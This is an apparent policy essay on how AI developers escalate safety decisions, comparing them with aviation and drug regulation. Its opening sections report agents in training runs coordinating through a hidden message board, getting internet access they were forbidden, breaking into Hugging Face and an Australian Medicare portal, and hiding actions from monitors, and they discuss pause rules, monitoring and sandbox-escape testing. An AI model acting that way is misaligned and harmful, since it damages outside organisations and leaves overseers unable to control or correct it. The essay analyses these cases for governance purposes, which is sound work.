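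If the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule's main strength is that they don't have to prove anything is wrong before pausing. If staff had treated the 19 July alarm this way, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, over two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

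The 30 minutes for an alert start when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be long after the activity begins. Monitoring is now mandatory for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also mandatory for Astra's other work with tools. OpenAI estimates monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate.

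The automatic duty to pause also covers only the most serious alerts, and OpenAI does not explain who decides if the three teams disagree. For now, the rule depends on someone answering the page, though OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody does.

The rule doesn't state a role for senior managers. They don't have to approve a pause, which is sensible, but OpenAI also doesn't specify who can extend a pause to other runs, decide what to tell outsiders, or approve a restart. Eight days later, the technical report listed these among the decisions for which OpenAI still had to clarify who was responsible. OpenAI could add a simple requirement that an executive be told of any serious pause within an hour and be able to extend it, but not end it alone.

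Someone also has to report what the company learns from an incident to the people who assess the model's abilities. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack might mean OpenAI had already passed the red lines in its own framework. When an agent breaks into a well-defended company, assessors should count that as evidence of its hacking ability, even though it wasn't a planned test.

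### Hugging Face

The following timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The dates are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves its first message for other agents on an internal service |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alarm, responders advise that no stop is required |
| 5–7 July | Staff find a serious break-in, repair the service and resume the tests |
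| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| 29 July–16 August | METR and Redwood Research spend six days at OpenAI |
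| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. It notified Hugging Face that day and the public a day later. Almost all the delay came before the discovery, which was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and 55 days after an OpenAI team had noticed the messages. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

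A law with a shorter reporting deadline would have helped little here, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. But some people at OpenAI had noticed parts of this one. One team saw activity on the agents' message board in May, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

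In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on its emergency controls and their effects. Receiving these briefings is a reasonable role for directors in the first few days, because it lets them check that management has done enough and told the right people, without taking over the technical response themselves.

### What the outside inquiry could examine

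Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

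OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the records the researchers read came from 7 July or later. The inquiry also didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The report therefore shows how the agents cooperated, but not why staff let the tests continue in June or whether the new alert rule works, which are the questions a board would most want an outsider to answer.

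OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The researchers reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted this in the text. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A company could agree to these terms before it has an incident. After an incident, the company has a stronger reason to narrow the questions, and investigators have to negotiate while the evidence is fresh.

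### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI delayed telling the government after it learned what its agent had done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

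Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. The company had documented the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training runs.

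At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia by emailing an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until 2:12 pm the next day. Staff then had to check whether the weakness was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email.

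| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record | At most 54 days |
| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency noticing it | 35 and a half hours |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days |

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to "understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said he now thought it was better to inform people with partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

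An early message listing what OpenAI didn't yet know would have let both sides investigate at the same time, since the agency had evidence on its own servers that OpenAI couldn't see. OpenAI was reporting its own agent's conduct, so it had less reason to check the facts first than if it had been accusing someone else of a break-in. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company has promised to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

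The choice of inbox also caused a delay, because someone skimming a public tip line would probably mistake an email about a vulnerability for routine advice from a researcher. A company that can't find a named contact should phone and start by saying that its own system broke in. Governments could help by publishing a phone number that someone answers at night.

### Three legal deadlines

OpenAI's governance framework promises to report incidents to authorities "within the required deadlines", but doesn't list the deadlines. They differ considerably.

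California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act sets a general deadline of 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm:

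- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment

Each deadline runs from when the company learns what it has to report, not from when the harm occurs. The EU Code also covers incidents in which the company only suspects that its model was involved, provided that involvement is reasonably likely.

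Suppose an agent in a training run hides its actions from the company's monitors and breaks into a hospital group's computers. Assume the incident meets the definitions in all three sets of rules, and that the company has adopted OpenAI's alert rule.

| Hour | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 0 | The monitoring system surfaces the activity |
| 0.5 | Latest time for the alert, if the company meets its target |
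| 1 | Staff pause the run unless they have shown that the alarm is false |
| 5 | Staff confirm that the agent deceived the monitors and broke into the hospital group |
| 11 | The hospital group finds altered drug doses in patients' records and tells the company |
| 35 | California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger |
| 77 | New York's 72-hour deadline |
| 125 | The EU Code's 5-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach |
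| 365 | California's ordinary 15-day deadline |

The company's most urgent step is to telephone the hospital group at hour 5, so that staff could check the records six hours before they would have found the altered doses themselves. This call isn't in the table, which lists only reporting duties owed to public authorities. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to tell the victim.

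Using the strictest deadline for every incident would spare staff from interpreting three legal definitions under time pressure. They could send a short first report within 24 hours and correct it later. Somebody could later use mistakes in that report against the company. Marking the report clearly as preliminary reduces this risk, and regulators could help by accepting corrections without penalty.

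The legal definitions can also leave out incidents that most people would expect a company to report. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways. The Medicare break-in probably would not have met this definition, because nobody was hurt and the agent took statistics. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting that incident to report it, nearly twice the longest deadline in the three sets of rules. Australia is considering its own reporting requirement for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one.

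### Who may restart

The restart of 7 July is the best argument for a separate approval. OpenAI's staff took the damaged service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew the agents had used before the hacking tests resumed. By just after midnight on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. Staff had fixed the weaknesses they found, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others, such as tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

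After the August pause, OpenAI said in its post of 18 August that it would hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it conducted smaller training runs and tests. These would assess the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and produce more evidence of alignment. The company reviewed other research jobs one by one and moved safety work to the more secure environments first.

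It did not publish a pass mark for the large run or say who would decide whether the evidence was good enough. The technical report that followed did not settle who could approve a restart either.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found several ways out, including through previously unknown flaws in software the company used. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them.

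This is a modest claim, because agents might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. The standard may be acceptable if staff can stop an agent within an hour of an alert, but it makes the monitors essential. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in their summer review could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and the reviewers had not checked OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, and reports of the announcement don't name anyone who approved the restart.

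The staff who know most about a paused run are often the most eager to restart it, because they have lost weeks of work and may have a product launch that depends on the result. They can explain the repairs, but even honest staff can accept weak evidence of safety. For example, if a test finds five flaws and staff fix them all, they may see this as proof that the system is safe, even though finding five flaws also suggests that there may be more.

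A company can let the research team prepare the case for restarting but give the decision to an executive who isn't responsible for the run's results. The person who ordered the pause should have to agree or object in writing, and someone who did not design the repairs should try to circumvent them. If the incident harmed an outside organisation, the restart could also need approval from the board's safety committee. The committee would have time to hold a call during an 11-day pause, even if it could not do so within 30 minutes of an alarm.

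If every restart requires a committee meeting, the engineer on duty will hesitate to pause a run. The fuller approval process should therefore apply only after staff confirm a breach or fail to explain the alarm. If they can show that the alarm was false, the person on duty should be able to restart the run the same night.

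## How aviation safety decisions are escalated

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a government certifies the design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this. American law doesn't require AI developers to get a similar approval. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned from an international panel of experts, the certification system has produced an exemplary record, with one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years.

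Compulsory approval did not prevent two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it. Official inquiries have documented who reviewed that software and what they knew at the time, in far more detail than anyone has published about a decision at an AI company.

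### Checking by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so federal law lets it delegate some of the work to qualified private people. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. They study analyses and test results and decide whether part of the design complies with the rules. The FAA supervises the unit and keeps some of these decisions for itself. The employees owe the FAA an honest finding, but their pay and promotion depend on the company whose design they are judging.

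Most aviation regulators delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider extensive delegation unsafe as long as the regulator stays closely involved. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. Supervisors don't have to repeat all the work, so the ratio alone doesn't show that supervision was inadequate. But some of the FAA engineers were new and had little airworthiness experience.

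The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance, and later delegated more of them. It kept the safety documents about MCAS at first, but then delegated those too. These changes moved decisions from the regulator to the manufacturer, the opposite of escalation. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

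The delegated staff were also under pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a survey that Boeing ran among these employees in 2016, at the height of the certification work. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the survey figures came from Boeing itself, and the international panel also found signs of undue pressure.

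Boeing's procedures made it harder for these employees to speak up. The panel found that an engineer with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside the company. Boeing allowed direct contact with the FAA only to clarify a technical method, and the engineer then had to give the company a summary of the conversation. The House investigators documented four cases in which delegated staff failed to represent the FAA's interests, though not every case broke a rule. In one case, an employee raised concerns in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which were central to both crashes. Boeing didn't properly address the concerns, and the employee didn't tell the FAA about them.

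### How the class of a failure sets the scrutiny

Engineers sort each possible failure of an aircraft system by how much harm it could do. The class then determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the manufacturer needs. The usual scheme for large aircraft has four main classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
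| Major | Much smaller safety margin, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or many deaths | 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it |

The manufacturer doesn't have to calculate the probability of a minor failure. The classification therefore determines how much checking is required, so an engineer who places a failure one class too low also reduces the checking that might reveal the mistake.

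Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, in a new position on the wing, changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing classed the loss of the software as minor and a more dangerous MCAS failure as hazardous, which carried a limit of 1 in 10 million. To assess the hazardous failure against that limit, Boeing multiplied its probability by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours would then meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard industry approach and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant to help choose flight tests.

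The classification also depended on how fast pilots would react. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds. Boeing assumed pilots could easily correct that. The panel found no studies that supported the four-second allowance. It also pointed out that test pilots know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight.

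Boeing had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly to unwanted MCAS activation. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the episode in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. A design that relies on one sensor can't meet the standard for a catastrophic failure, so if Boeing had used its test pilot's response time, it would have had to connect MCAS to both of the aircraft's sensors or find some other protection.

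### The change that nobody reviewed as a whole

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the rule for changed products, a manufacturer has to show that the parts it changed, and those affected by the change, comply with the rules. Parts that the change doesn't affect don't need to be certified again. But the panel found that the process dealt poorly with changes that add up or interact, and nobody had to assess the whole aircraft again.

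In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed with the decision, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this employee told the agency about it.

The original MCAS worked at high speed. In March 2016, two senior programme managers approved a redesign that gave it more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House investigators couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

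The redesign of MCAS should have led to a new hazard analysis and another FAA review. Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the redesign and didn't repeat it. It also left several documents unchanged, including a table of possible failures that still listed the earlier limits on what MCAS could do. The description of MCAS was spread across so many documents, sent to separate groups at the FAA, that nobody there could easily see what it could do after the redesign.

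After the first crash, Boeing reviewed these omissions with the FAA and concluded that none broke a rule. A draft FAA review in February 2019 also found no violation. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after that crash.

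Most of this resulted from one fault in the process, which let Boeing judge whether a change was significant enough to reopen the safety analysis. Boeing's schedule and training budget depended on the answer. A better rule would reopen the analysis automatically whenever a change gives software more power over the aircraft or removes a limit that the earlier analysis relied on. Certification did not bring any of these problems to Boeing's directors, although shareholders later sued them over their oversight of safety.

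### The risk estimate after the first crash

The FAA's main tool for a fault in aircraft already in service is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft, or to operate them differently. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash in Indonesia, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required operators to update the flight manual with instructions for stopping uncontrolled stabiliser movement. The FAA had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, and expected the new version by July 2019.

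On 3 December, FAA staff estimated what would happen if the fleet kept flying with the directive but without the redesign. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, or about one every two years, with over 2,900 deaths. They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired.

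A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the estimate on 11 December, and the FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA did not plan to accept 15 crashes, so the practical question was how likely a crash was before July. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, there would be one every 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in service the following March would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months. On these rough figures, which are not the FAA's, the chance of another crash before the repair was about 2%.

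An official could have found 2% tolerable, although it is a very high risk by the standards of an industry that aims for one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption about pilots:

| Share of pilots who respond wrongly | Rough chance of a crash in seven months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 69% |

The FAA had little reason to trust the first row, because a crew had just failed to save an aircraft. Boeing's own test pilot had also failed in the simulator, although the FAA apparently didn't know that. A second crash after three months is much less surprising if one of the lower two rows was right, though it doesn't prove which row was.

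The estimate also seems not to have gone high enough in the organisation. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House investigators that he wasn't familiar with its details, and the FAA declined to tell them which other senior leaders had known about it. A prediction of repeated fatal crashes should have gone automatically to the head of the agency, with its most important assumption and a range of estimates. The head of the agency might have made the same decision, but would have known the predicted risk when making it.

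### Grounding the fleet

The aircraft in Ethiopia crashed on Sunday, 10 March 2019. On Monday, the FAA said publicly that it had no data that justified action. By Tuesday, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. On Tuesday evening, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, announced that his staff had found no basis for a grounding.

On Wednesday morning, Boeing held an urgent call with Bahrami and other officials. Its staff showed that the flight paths of the two aircraft matched, and reported that a part found at the crash site was in the position that could allow MCAS to activate. Bahrami said he went straight to Elwell's office and told him "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m. that day, citing this evidence and improved satellite data.

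The other authorities had much the same information on Tuesday as the FAA, but they grounded the aircraft until someone could show that it was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence that it was unsafe before grounding it. The FAA's approach protects airlines from expensive false alarms, but it was hard to defend after two similar crashes of a new aircraft in less than five months. It also left the FAA waiting for the manufacturer to supply much of the evidence against its own product. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule, which makes pausing the default, is better in this respect.

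The grounding lasted until November 2020. Boeing couldn't deliver the aircraft until the FAA was satisfied, which gave the FAA a power over Boeing that the agency had barely used during certification. FAA (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues the agency had to resolve.

### The accountable executive

Airlines also need rules for everyday decisions after the FAA has certified an aircraft. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations requires them to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, assessing the risks and checking that the remedies work. The FAA introduced this requirement for airlines in 2015. In 2024 it extended the requirement to others, including the main aircraft manufacturers, and gave them time to comply.

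The company must name an accountable executive, who has final authority over the operations covered by the company's certificate, controls the money and staff those operations need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. Because the executive controls the budget, they can't blame a lack of money for a missing safeguard. Other managers can run the safety management system day to day, but they must report to the executive on how well it is working.

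The company must also specify which levels of management can accept safety risks. The FAA does not prescribe the levels. An airline might let a shift manager accept a small risk, require a vice president for a larger one, and reserve the most serious acceptable risks for the accountable executive. Nobody, however senior, should be able to accept a risk above the acceptable limit. In the hypothetical virus case, the product chief could approve a minor change to the filter's wording, but two breaches in a month would go to the chief executive, and nobody could approve a launch with no working filter.

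Part 5 also requires a new risk assessment for events such as introducing or revising a system, changing operating procedures, and discovering a new hazard or a safeguard that doesn't work. The 2016 redesign of MCAS would clearly have been a revision. Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. Pilots and others can also report to a separate NASA programme, which removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. People may be more willing to admit a mistake to an agency that can't punish them.

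A company can satisfy most of these rules on paper while its employees are still afraid to raise safety concerns. Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system when an expert panel ordered by Congress examined the company. The panel reported in February 2024 that senior management and the rest of the staff saw the company's safety culture differently, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

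### Investigators who don't regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board, an agency independent of the FAA, leads investigations of airline crashes in the United States. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't order anyone to adopt them, but the FAA has to respond to its recommendations. Separating the investigator from the regulator matters because an investigation may find that the regulator was part of the cause. When a crash happens abroad, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft takes part.

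Indonesia's investigators took almost a year to publish their final report on the first MAX crash. A thorough inquiry therefore can't replace a quick decision on whether to keep flying. It is more useful afterwards, because people outside the regulator can check the regulator's decisions against its findings. When the FAA reviewed the repaired MAX, it went through the recommendations of the Indonesian investigators, the American safety board and the international panel.

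A Senate Commerce Committee staff report concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests during this review. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing and the FAA had misjudged in the original certification. The staff also found that FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review of the crashes.

### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. It gives the FAA a role in approving the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf and penalises managers who interfere with them. It also called for extending safety management systems to manufacturers.

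The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) urged the FAA to implement the law "without delay". Progress was mixed. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations the Inspector General made in February 2021, but Gates (2021) quotes the conclusion that "much work remains". The FAA did not update its general rule on system safety assessments until 2024, although an expert group had recommended an update in 2001.

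The law required modern crew-alerting systems on large aircraft that the FAA certified after December 2022. The two remaining MAX models missed the deadline, so Congress exempted them and asked for other safety improvements instead. The exemption may have been reasonable, since pilots can make mistakes when they switch between aircraft with different alerts, but it also shows that a legislature, like a company, can relax a safety requirement for a late product.

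The most serious test came on 5 January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight, killing no one. The cause was missing bolts, not a design flaw, so the incident is only weak evidence about the reformed certification process. But the FAA acted much faster this time. It grounded 171 of the aircraft within a day and then capped Boeing's monthly MAX production.

The FAA's oversight of Boeing's production remained weak. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures* describes an October 2024 Inspector General audit that found weaknesses limiting the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems with the 737 and 787. In September 2025, the FAA nonetheless began letting Boeing issue some final airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft again, a job the agency had taken back for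 the MAX in 2019. FAA inspectors continued to issue the rest. Returning this authority in stages is sensible because the FAA can compare the aircraft Boeing certifies with those its own inspectors certify, and can reverse the decision.

### What AI developers can copy

The comparison with AI works better for some features of aviation than for others.

| Aviation | Closest equivalent in AI | Does it carry over? |
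|---|---|---|
| Hazard classes that set the level of scrutiny | Capability thresholds | Yes as a ranking, but not with the same probabilities |
| Company staff who act for the regulator | Safety staff who act only for the developer | Only where a regulator can supervise them |
| New analysis after a significant change | Anthropic's comparison with models it has already analysed | Yes |
| An accountable executive | The chief executive, sometimes with a safety officer or a delegate | Yes |
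| Confidential reporting | Anonymous channels that California requires | Yes |
| Independent accident investigation | Inquiries on terms the developer accepts | Yes, with a legal right to evidence |
| Grounding | EU powers of withdrawal and informal American restrictions | Partly |

The accountable executive is the easiest part of aviation's system to copy, since it requires no measurements and no new agency. Under a rule like Part 5, OpenAI's chief executive could still let a delegate decide on a release, but would be accountable for the result as the person who controls the computing budget and the staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would fit the role only if they controlled those resources, so the chief executive is the better choice.

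Developers could also list the events that always require a new assessment, as Part 5 does. In the MAX case, each group at the FAA saw only part of MCAS, which suggests that one team should see the complete list of changes.

Aviation practice also strengthens METR's case for root-cause investigations of AI incidents. OpenAI could keep the May warnings out of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but an airline can't stop crash investigators from examining the month before a crash. AI investigators would need legal powers similar to those of crash investigators, and a separate organization should probably handle prosecutions and fines.

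Delegation is a more awkward model for AI. AI developers already let their own employees judge their own models, and most have nobody like the FAA to answer to. Before using those employees, a government would need enough experts to supervise them, a list of decisions it never delegates, and a rule that lets each employee call the regulator without telling a manager. Delegating first and adding supervision later would recreate the arrangement that failed at Boeing.

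### What AI lacks

Aviation's failure estimates depend on parts that fail in familiar ways. If a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours and a second sensor fails independently at the same rate, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Two filters on an AI model may share a blind spot, and an attacker who finds it will use it again and tell others, so nobody can multiply the filters' failure rates with much confidence. Unlike a sensor, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

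Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. If a system runs for a number of hours without failing, one can be about 95% confident that its hourly failure rate is below three divided by that number. Showing a rate below 1 in 10 million per hour would take 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 3,400 years on one machine. A popular AI model with a million simultaneous users could reach that total in 30 hours, but only after release. Even then, a failure such as helping someone with a weapon would be harder to notice than a crash.

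AI models also have shorter service records than aircraft. Boeing has built versions of the 737 for more than half a century, while AI developers replace their best models within months. The difference is smaller for a new version of an aircraft. The 737 MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months before its first crash, and Boeing's confidence in older versions made it too confident about the new one. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it treated a year without incidents on its last model as evidence that the next one is safe.

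A developer can switch off a model on its own servers more easily than a regulator can ground 387 aircraft at 59 airlines, unless the model's weights have been published. Deciding when to order a stop is harder. American officials had no published standard when they made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, whereas Boeing could at least read the requirements for certifying the MAX.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. This concern is greater for AI, because people understand the systems less well and write the rules sooner. A regulator could publish its criteria and still keep the power to stop a model that meets all of them, as long as it explains its reasons and reviews the decision by a fixed date.

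## How drug safety decisions are escalated

A new medicine can't go on sale until a government approves it. But nobody can find out what a drug does to people without giving it to some of them, so many of the hardest decisions come up while patients are already taking it. In the United States, a decision about a medicine can escalate at six points. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes most of the binding decisions. The "sponsor" is the company or institution that starts a trial and takes responsibility for it.

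| Point | Who decides | Who advises | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | The committee | Experts it chooses to consult | The hospital or university, or the sponsor through fees |
| Data monitoring committee | The sponsor | The committee | The sponsor |
| Clinical hold | The FDA, usually a division director | FDA reviewers | Taxpayers and industry fees |
| Advisory committee | The FDA | Outside experts | The FDA |
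| Approval | The FDA | FDA reviewers, and the advisory committee if the FDA calls one | The company, for the trials and a fee of over $4 million; taxpayers for part of the review |
| Monitoring after sale | The company, and the FDA if it steps in | Doctors and patients who report side effects | Mostly the company |

Drug companies pay for much of this system, just as AI developers often pay for their own outside reviews. But a drug company can't overrule the ethics committee or the FDA.

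### Permission to begin

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in American rules, has to approve a trial before it enrols anyone. According to FDA guidance from 2006, the committee checks that the risks to participants are as low as sound research allows and reasonable given the expected benefit. It needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution.

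A hospital or university can refuse a trial its ethics committee has approved, but can't approve one the committee has refused. At OpenAI, the chief executive can go ahead with a release the Safety Advisory Group opposes. Under the hospital rule, the chief executive could stop a release the group had cleared, but couldn't start one the group had rejected. An AI developer could adopt this rule without a new law.

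The sponsor also sends its plans to the FDA. The trial needs the ethics committee's explicit approval, but it doesn't need the FDA's if the agency raises no objection within 30 days. A deadline like this protects companies from waiting indefinitely for an answer, but it is safe only if the agency has enough people to read the plans in time.

### Results the company can't see

In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. A small group of outsiders, called the data monitoring committee, therefore checks whether the drug is killing people while the trial is still running. The committee looks at "unblinded" results, meaning results separated by treatment. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health recommended such committees because people closely involved in a trial may not be objective about its early results.

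US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent. But the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. This guidance is still a draft and will replace the 2006 version when it is final.

The sponsor or the trial's steering committee chooses the members, usually doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Apart from their fee, members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. This rule is much stricter than Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer, whose success depends "entirely" on AI companies. The FDA also advises against members with strong views on the treatment, a standard that, applied to AI, would rule out some of the best-informed safety researchers.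 The agency acknowledges that defining independence too narrowly can exclude the people who know most.

The committee's members agree to a written charter before they see any results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out what questions the committee will answer, when it will meet, what data it will receive and what it can recommend. A separate statistician, with no say in how the sponsor runs the trial, prepares the unblinded figures. The sponsor's staff can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but they leave before the committee compares the treatments.

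Sharing a trial's interim results is risky even if the groups are labelled only "A" and "B", because anyone who sees that B is doing better may guess which drug it is. Doctors might then steer their patients towards one group, and a company might change the trial's goal to one that its drug seemed likely to meet. The FDA therefore wants changes to the trial's goal to come from people who haven't seen the results.

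After a closed session, the committee usually recommends that the trial continue as designed, and its report may be a single sentence. It can also recommend lowering the dose, warning patients, pausing enrolment or ending the trial. If it recommends any of these, it gives the sponsor only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide.

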